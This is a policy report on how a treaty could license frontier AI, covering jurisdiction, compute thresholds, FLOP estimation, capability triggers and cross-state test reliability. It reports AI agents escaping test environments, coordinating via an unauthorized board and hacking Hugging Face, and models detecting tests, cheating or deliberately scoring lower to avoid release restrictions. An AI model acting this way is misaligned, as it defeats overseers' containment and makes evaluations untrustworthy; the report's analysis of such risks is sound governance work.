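# Which Frontier AI Activities Need a License, and Which State Issues It

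## What a treaty on AI licensing would have to settle

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, often in data centers far from the head office, and sell access to them across borders. One proposal for controlling the risks is to require a company to get a license from a public authority before it trains such a model, uses it or offers it to customers. Most countries already require licenses for nuclear power stations and new medicines. A treaty could oblige its member states to require them for frontier AI. Its drafters would have to decide which activities need a license and, since one model may involve several countries, which state issues it, or leave one or both choices to each state.

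### Permission and notice

A license is permission that a public authority must give before an activity may lawfully begin or continue, so an applicant has to wait for the authority's answer. Under weaker duties, a company can proceed without one. A registration duty requires it to enter its name or its model in an official register. A reporting duty requires it to send the authority certain facts, such as the size of a model or the details of an accident, and a transparency duty requires it to publish them.

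Most current AI laws impose only this weaker kind of duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company whose model crosses a set size must notify the European Commission but need not wait for approval. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) worked similarly in the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the order's duties for developers of very large models as reporting requirements.

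A rule that developers must test a model before release becomes a license only if they must also wait for an authority to accept the results. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. That power comes close to licensing, but unless developers must also pass an audit before they start, they can proceed until an institute intervenes.

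Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to developers. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that it is safe. A license suits Miotti and Wasil's view, because a developer must make its case before it gets permission. But a licensing authority that relied on current safety tests would be deciding on inconclusive evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, wrote in 2024 that such tests could not yet certify a system as safe.

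### Training runs and the stages after them

A training run is the process that produces a model. The developer's computers pass large amounts of data through the model, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) slightly each time. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. In this report, FLOP figures give the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the computers.

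A common approximation of the compute needed to train the language models behind today's chatbots is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Six is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × (10^12) × (1.8 × 10^13), or 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

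A job of that size appeals to regulators largely because it needs a great deal of hardware in a known place. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model, so most treaty proposals use a FLOP figure as a first filter, though the figures differ by several orders of magnitude. Experts also disagree about what to count. Some would include only pre-training, the long first phase on general data, while others would add the computation used to refine the model afterwards, or even to run it. Until a treaty settles this, two states with the same number in their laws may have different thresholds.

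A license could cover a model's training, its internal use after that, and then its release. In internal use, the developer's own staff test the model or put it to work inside the company. At release, outsiders get access to the model or a copy of it. The strictest proposals start before development. Writing in *Statement* as head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to adopt licensing "both pre-development and pre-release".

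Internal use is easy to overlook, but the events of 2026 make it hard to defend leaving it out of a treaty. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during a company's own tests, which a release license alone would not cover. A treaty might also sensibly name one state to license training and another to license release, because training happens at particular sites while a company can release a model in a hundred countries on the same day.

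### Which states may regulate the same act

International law already limits which states may regulate an activity, but the limits are loose. Lawyers call a state's authority to make law for some person or conduct prescriptive jurisdiction. In the conventional account, which Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, sets out before disputing it, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. Three kinds of connection matter most for AI:

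- **Territory.** A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders. This covers a data center, and equally a sale to a local customer.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate what its nationals do abroad. Companies have a nationality too, normally that of the state where they are incorporated.
- **Substantial effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its territory. A state that wanted to regulate foreign training on this ground would have to rely partly on a forecast, because a half-trained model has usually affected nobody yet.

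The remaining grounds for jurisdiction fit frontier AI less well. A state may act against conduct abroad that harms its nationals or is directed against its security, but an ordinary training run is not directed against anyone. Universal jurisdiction, which requires no connection to the state, is limited to offenses such as piracy and genocide.

None of these grounds excludes the others. In 1926, for example, the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the Lotus reached Constantinople, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey had broken no rule of international law and that both states had jurisdiction. States later narrowed this overlap by treaty. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state and the officer's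 own state may prosecute an officer over a collision on the high seas. General international law would likewise let several states each require a license for the same AI model, and it would take a treaty to limit which of them may do so.

In the same Lotus judgment, the court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A state with a genuine connection to a training run in a foreign data center may therefore forbid the run if it is unlicensed, but may not send inspectors there without the host state's consent. How a state can enforce its rule depends on what is on its own territory. The host of the data center can inspect the building and cut the power. The developer's home state can fine the company and question its directors. A state where the company has only customers can block sales and seize local assets. Aguirre's list of demands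 includes a similar measure, that countries should shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Criddle thinks the conventional account gives states too much authority to legislate beyond their borders. Criddle argues that a foreign law violates a people's right to self-determination when it subjects them to norms they have not freely accepted, and the examples include the EU law that constrains how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. Other scholars defend such laws as a way to secure global public goods or to push reluctant governments into negotiation, and Criddle concedes that few international lawyers doubt states' broad authority to pass them. On Criddle's account, however, a state does no wrong when it applies abroad a norm that the other people has accepted by treaty. Members of a licensing treaty could thus apply the agreed rules to one another's companies without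 meeting this objection. The objection would still apply if they imposed the rules on companies from states that have not joined.

### Treaties and appeals up to December 2026

No treaty in force in early December 2026 requires states to license frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no duty to license. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, do not issue permits either. Stokel-Walker explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that their task is to assess evidence and build agreement among countries.

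Governments came closer to addressing the subject in September 2026, when leaders met in New York for the General Assembly. Finland and Norway led the best-supported appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The published signatories include leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission, but not the United States or China. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) overstates the appeal by describing it as a call for binding government oversight. The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they did not ask for a duty to obtain permission.

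Singapore's foreign minister went further towards a treaty, telling the Assembly that states should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and usually leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, so even if states adopted one, they might still have to decide what triggers a license and which state issues it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the Security Council the same week. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), both wanted international cooperation on safety standards, and Altman also asked for fast incident reporting. Of these September appeals, only Aguirre's called for licenses, and it addressed countries individually.

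The main obstacle, US opposition, was also clear that week. In a speech to the Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States did reach a deal with China on AI incidents, but the Center on International Cooperation calls it narrow. If the United States keeps to Trump's position, a licensing treaty might have to start without the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its rules for non-parties would matter from the first day.

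Two later texts also moved toward licensing but did not require it. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the declaration reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. A state could build a licensing system on these commitments, but the declaration itself does not require approval for any activity.

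Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Such a framework could include licensing or rely on reports alone.

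### Four states and one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer based in state A trains a single model, using 6×10^25 FLOP in state B and 5×10^25 FLOP in state C. It then sells access to the model in state D. All four states have joined a treaty that requires them to license frontier AI, and each has set a compute threshold in its law.

| State | Connection to the model | Training on its territory | Threshold for a license |
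|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home state of the developer | None | 10^26 FLOP |
| B | State of training | 6×10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| C | State of training | 5×10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| D | State of use | None | 10^25 FLOP |

Training the whole model took 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is 10% more than the threshold in A, B and C and eleven times the threshold in D. But B and C each hosted less than 10^26 FLOP, and A and D hosted no training. Each state still has a recognized ground for regulating part of what the developer did. A can rely on the developer's nationality, B and C on the training in their territory, and D on the sales in its territory. If D also wants to regulate the training, it could perhaps rely on the training's effects in D.

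Which of these activities needs a license depends on the rules the four states choose. B and C might count only the operations performed on their own soil, or the model's full total. D might apply its lower threshold only to the sale, or try to apply it to the training as well. The four states could also agree on a single threshold, or base licensing on the model's capabilities or the company's size instead of FLOP.

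The treaty would also have to settle which state issues the license. For example, a developer might be based in state A, whose government knows the company, use computers in states B and C, and intend its model for people in state D. The treaty could choose one of these states, require several to agree, or let each decide for itself. The developer could therefore need as many as four licenses, or none.

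## One compute threshold for all states

In the four-state example, a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would fall under only state D's licensing law, because D's threshold is lower than the others'. The simplest way to remove that difference is to write one threshold into the treaty and require every member to use it.

A FLOP threshold is attractive largely because an authority can apply it before a training run begins, when it has to decide on the license and has no finished model to test. The developer already knows roughly how much computation it will use, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. Two governments that distrust each other can also calculate the figure independently from the same physical facts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence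 Research Institute, relies on this to verify limits on training. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford the thousands of chips needed to reach it.

### Estimating the size of a run

An inspector who can see the hardware needs four numbers: the count of chips, the peak speed of each, the utilization and the running time. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them run at 40% utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8×10^6 seconds, the total is

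10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8×10^6) ≈ 3.1×10^25 FLOP.

Utilization is usually the least certain of the four. The same run comes to 2.3×10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization and 3.9×10^25 at 50%, so the inspector can be confident that it passed 10^25 either way. The method is less useful close to a threshold. Training the model in the four-state example took only 10% more than 10^26 FLOP, and no outsider could establish from the hardware alone that it had passed the threshold. A treaty also has to specify whether each 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

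The developer can make a second estimate from the model's design, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the estimate is 6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13), or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then trained V3's base version further to make R1, and Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4×10^24. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6×10^25 for V3, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above a 10^25 threshold. If the hardware and design estimates differ by much more than the uncertainty in utilization, the authority has reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

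All this assumes the authority knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how well states could enforce a compute limit, leaving legal and political obstacles aside. They expect that inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work could together control a known site, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. Hidden sites are much harder to control. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images, but one with 1,000 is harder to spot because it can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets.

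At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A thousand of them complete 10^24 FLOP in the same time, or 10^25 in under ten months. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore already close to the limit of what states could detect without the developer's cooperation. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

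How far a threshold spares small developers also depends on how high it is. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million in chip time, and a run of 10^22 costs about $14,000, which a university department could pay.

### The figures in the draft treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for international agreements that name thresholds, all published in 2025 and none by a government. The four are Scher and colleagues' draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI development.

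| Proposal | License or approval needed above | Training prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

Miotti and colleagues would thus start licensing at ten times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The main reason is that the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. They reject licensing as a route to superintelligence, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align such a system with human values. Their approval stage between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is a license in this report's sense, but inspectors would use it mainly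 to check that developers stick to permitted training methods.

They also deliberately chose a low threshold, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and they consider a threshold that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. Several strong models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with about 5×10^24 FLOP, only slightly above the level at which their ban begins. Their treaty would ban new models trained with that much compute but let people keep using the existing ones.

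Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would let a company train a model with between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP if it has a license. This only makes sense if an authority can tell which applications to refuse. A state that doubts this has reason to prefer thresholds closer to those of Scher and colleagues, while a state that trusts its regulators can accept the wider licensed range. Negotiators could therefore agree on every technical fact about compute and still differ by a factor of a thousand over where the ban should start.

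Earlier proposals varied at least as much. Scholefield and colleagues list regulation thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil in 2023, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Some of these plans set more than one threshold. Bilge would have reserved training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibited it everywhere above 2.5×10^25. Miotti's threshold for regulation rose ten-thousandfold between the 2023 proposal and *A Narrow Path*.

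Two of the 2025 drafts also limit computing speed, which restricts how quickly anyone could reach the banned amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten give the limits as 10^20 operations per second for Aguirre and 10^19 for Miotti and colleagues. A facility running without pause would need at least 116 days to perform 10^27 operations at Aguirre's limit, and more than three years at Miotti's. Scher and colleagues instead require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an unmonitored group of that size would take about five years to complete 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization.

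### What counts toward the total

A shared figure is of little use without shared counting rules, and the treaty has to settle at least four matters.

The first is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on smaller or more specialized data. If each run counts separately, a developer can train a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 9×10^24 and never reach 10^25. Adding the runs together closes that loophole, but it also puts a student above the threshold for fine-tuning, on one chip, a copy of a published model that was trained with 2×10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deal with this by separately banning further training above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues set no number for fine-tuning and would use a capability trigger, requiring a license for changes that make a model more capable.

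Synthetic data, text that one AI model generates for another to train on, can matter even more. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with one trillion parameters uses 2 × 10^12 × 10^13, or 2×10^25 FLOP, to generate 10 trillion tokens. Training a new model with 100 billion parameters on that text takes only 6×10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 2.6×10^25 FLOP if the authority counts the compute used to generate the text, which is above a 10^25 threshold, and 6×10^24 FLOP if it doesn't, which is below.

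Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a large one by using the large model's outputs. These outputs may be few and take little compute to generate, so counting that compute adds little to the small model's total. A stricter rule could also count the compute used to train the large model. That rule would have to be limited to deliberate imitation, because AI-written text is now all over the web and nearly every new model learns something from older ones. The small model's developer may also not know how much compute went into the large one, particularly if a foreign company keeps that figure secret.

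Discarded runs are easier in principle. Developers make many trial runs and abandon some large ones when training goes wrong. A run that added nothing to the final model's capabilities can reasonably be left out. But if the developer resumed from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the earlier computation belongs in the total. An inspector who measures chip use sees all the computation together and would need the developer's records to separate the runs. It may be simpler to count everything at the licensing stage and let the developer prove what to subtract.

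### How a fixed figure ages

The most familiar objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep learning to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3×10^24 in a year and 3.7×10^23 in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 study, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction by itself.

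DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were near the frontier when they were released in 2025, yet each took less than half of 10^25 FLOP to train. Neither would have needed a training license under Miotti and colleagues' threshold or Aguirre's.

Other gains do not show up in the training total. Since OpenAI introduced its o-series of reasoning models in 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem many times, before it answers. That computation happens when someone uses the model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as an early sign that their treaty might stop working if states delay. They also concede that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when used, governments would have to control use as well as training, which requires more intrusive measures.

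Distillation also weakens the threshold. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's o1-mini on standard mathematics tests. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 1.5×10^21 FLOP. Training the original 32-billion-parameter model, made by Alibaba, took roughly 3.5×10^24 FLOP, so the total was well under 10^25. A threshold can cover a large model, but it does little about smaller models distilled from it unless the large model's license restricts who may use its outputs. Anthropic (2026) treats this as a security problem, and its policy framework would have developers watch for unauthorized distillation and report it.

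Compute is still a useful trigger for a license. The largest training runs produce the most capable models, and requiring a license at that stage lets a state intervene as early as it can. But a permanent threshold would cover less and less of what its drafters were worried about.

### The dispute over 10^25 in the United States

American politicians and companies have been arguing about the opposite error, a threshold that is too low. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, so this is not a licensing bill. But the bill's duties apply to frontier models, and it sets the threshold for those at 10^25 FLOP.

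David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked that threshold the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticized the threshold again on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he complained that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

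Sacks has a point about the number. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes $14 million in chip time, which many well-funded startups can afford, and the price will fall. But the framework Anthropic published in June covers only developers that pass the compute threshold and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language. A bill that kept the revenue or spending condition would exempt most startups however much compute they used. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had already answered similar criticism in August, writing that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies.

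The dispute over the figure reflects a disagreement about its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading companies should rise as their models grow, which makes 10^25 FLOP out of date, while one meant to identify models that could do serious harm should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold annual rate, efficiency gains close a hundredfold gap in a little over four years, so a run of 10^25 FLOP in early 2031 might produce a model as capable as today's best. If the purpose is to prevent serious harm, 10^25 is therefore a reasonable place to start, even though it is far below the frontier.

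The same change affects the drafts that put their ban at 10^27. When Miotti and colleagues published theirs in April 2025, no publicly known model had used that much computation. If Sacks's figure is right, the leading models have now reached it, and a treaty that adopted the ban today would stop the largest developers from going further. That would be much harder to negotiate than a limit no one had reached.

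### Changing the figure by technical annex

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a treaty body can update the number. Scher and colleagues propose a threshold that they expect states to change, both during negotiations and afterwards. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil proposed that member states meet at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggested revising the threshold as often as every couple of months. At the threefold annual rate, the figure would drift by a factor of three between yearly reviews, or by about 20% if reviews took place every two months.

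The leaked bill illustrates what happens without such a power. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim was not writing about the FLOP line, but a number in the main text of a treaty would be even harder to change than one in a statute. An ordinary amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, so members would have two different thresholds while some parliaments delayed.

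A technical annex avoids most of this. The main text would oblige each state to require a license for any training run above "the figure in Annex A", and the annex would contain the threshold, the estimation method and the counting rules. States would agree in advance to a quicker procedure for changing the annex, like the one the Chemical Weapons Convention has for technical changes. If the Convention's Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and binds every member 180 days after notice of the approval. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides.

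Even this can be slow. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a group of Novichok nerve agents to the convention's annex on chemicals, and the change took effect about 20 months later, in June 2020. At the threefold annual rate, training efficiency would increase sixfold in that time. Drafters could avoid the delay by writing into the annex a schedule that lowers the threshold by a set factor each year unless the members vote to stop it. They would then need a rule for training runs already under way when the threshold drops.

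Drafters also have to decide whether a state may opt out of a change to the threshold. Under the 1972 London Convention on dumping waste at sea, a change to an annex does not bind a member that declares within 100 days that it cannot accept it. An opt-out makes it easier to recruit members, but in a licensing treaty it would bring back the conflicting thresholds that the single figure was supposed to remove. Scher and colleagues would instead put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and let a small number of states make changes so that the treaty can respond quickly. Other members would have to accept a threshold that two governments set.

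An annex cannot solve the problem of detection, though. At the threefold rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips will need only 1,000 in just over two years, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the threshold comes down. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. A lower training threshold would also not cover a model that becomes dangerous because its users run it for longer. To cover that, states would have to amend the treaty itself or include a second trigger from the start.

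## Triggers based on capability or developer size

Capability is the usual candidate for a second trigger. A developer would need a license if tests showed that its model could do certain dangerous things. States could also require a license from every developer whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount.

### The case for capability

Governments worry about what an AI model can do, or what someone could do with it, and training compute indicates this only indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that rules built on several layers of proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. A capability trigger removes one layer. Suppose a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP can break into the control systems of power stations, while a model trained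 with 2×10^26 FLOP can only forecast the weather. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require a license only for the weather model, whereas a capability trigger would require one only for the hacking model. A capability trigger also remains useful as training becomes more efficient, because a model with the dangerous capability needs a license however little compute was used to train it.

Which models a capability trigger covers depends heavily on its wording. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the general definition in Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It applied even if the developer had added safeguards against those uses. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later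 vetoed, instead used general performance, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standardized tests) is at most a year behind the best. A model therefore stops counting as frontier once its rivals are more than a year ahead, even though it is as capable as before. That makes sense for a treaty that supervises the leading companies, but a treaty against serious harm needs a fixed threshold. It also needs tests for particular dangers because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, a system can be dangerous in one area and still score poorly in general. Biden's order addressed one such case by setting a separate compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its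 general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### Why capability suits a release license better

An authority that receives an application for a training run has no model to test yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that capabilities would be a more direct trigger than compute, but notes that people often discover them only after training, or even after release. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that definitions based on capabilities are hard to use for regulating development but can work between the end of training and release.

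Drafters could try to avoid this problem by using a forecast, as the 2024 draft of SB 1047 did. The developer and the authority might then disagree in good faith about what a planned model will be able to do, and neither could prove its case until the run ended. Another option is to test saved copies of the model during training and halt the run if one crosses the threshold. By then the developer may have spent most of its money, and some abilities appear only in the later phases of training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a model's dangerous capabilities may be indeterminate until training is complete, and perhaps even afterward.

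They also object that if a dangerous test result triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. A company that tests its model thoroughly needs a license, while a competitor that tests an equally dangerous model less thoroughly does not. A treaty could reduce this problem by having the authority choose the tests and either run or supervise them.

A model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A state that waits for test results before requiring a license therefore needs separate rules on how developers contain models during testing.

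### Whether two states would reach the same result

A treaty can set a common capability threshold only if two states that test the same model usually get the same result. Government testers have published some evidence on how much results depend on the test method. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which nine members of an international network of AI safety institutes tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In the cybersecurity part, two openly released models attempted two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode CTF and Cybench, in which the agent must find hidden text by breaking a code or breaking into a computer system.

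The choice of task collection affected success rates most. Under the standard settings, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while the other model succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. If a treaty required a license for any model that solves half of "standard hacking tasks", a state using Intercode would require licenses for both models and a state using Cybench would require none.

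Agreeing on one collection would remove that conflict, but differences in elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, would remain. Seah and colleagues found several ways in which testers can get different scores from the same model:

- **Randomness.** Testers can set how varied a model's output is. On Intercode, the average score of one model fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest setting.
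- **Length of the attempt.** After 150,000 tokens the models had solved barely 5% of Cybench tasks, roughly half of what they managed with a much larger allowance.
- **Faulty equipment.** In 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, a keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.
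- **Scoring.** About half of the Intercode puzzles were solved on some attempts and failed on others. A state that averages ten attempts would give such a model a lower score than a state that counts any single success.

Other variations mattered less. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. But these results come from only two models, and Seah and colleagues warn that more capable ones may make better use of a larger allowance. They recommend trying several settings on a few tasks first, then using the best ones for each model in the full test. A treaty could require a search for the best settings instead of prescribing fixed ones.

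The exercise was also much more cooperative than licensing would be. Singapore ran most of the tests on fraud and data leaks centrally, and the other participants helped to judge the results, so the exercise did not show whether nine authorities working separately would have classified a model the same way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises by the network since November 2024 and finds none published after the third. The United States, home to several of the most important developers, did not take part in the third exercise.

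A shared test can also give both states the same wrong answer, because some models recognize when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. That evaluation concerned the model's conduct, so the figure does not directly measure errors in capability tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that, in some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release. This finding is more worrying for licensing, because a capability trigger imposes such a restriction and future models could learn about it from the treaty.

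Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which provides a way to measure how well models tell tests from real use, notes that a model may cheat once it knows it is being tested. A high score obtained by cheating is weak evidence of real hacking ability. But poor settings, broken environments and deliberate underperformance all lower scores, so states would have good reason to check the transcripts for cheating and then adopt the highest result that any member obtained. Averaging the results would favor the developer whose model faced the weakest testers.

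A capability trigger is fair only if testers in different states have similar access to the model. A developer might give its home state a version without safeguards and engineers to help test it, while another state gets only the public version. The public version may refuse a hacking task that the underlying model could complete. If the treaty regulates what the model can do, testers everywhere need the version without safeguards, and the developer needs assurance that they will not leak it.

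### How the US voluntary framework selects models

In June 2026, the United States adopted a capability trigger for a voluntary review rather than a license. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to authorize mandatory licensing.

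The trigger concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the framework also exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models do not yet match the best American ones, which may explain the choice, but the exemption is not based on capability. If an open-weight model reached the NSA's threshold, the case for reviewing it before release would be stronger than for a closed model, because its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

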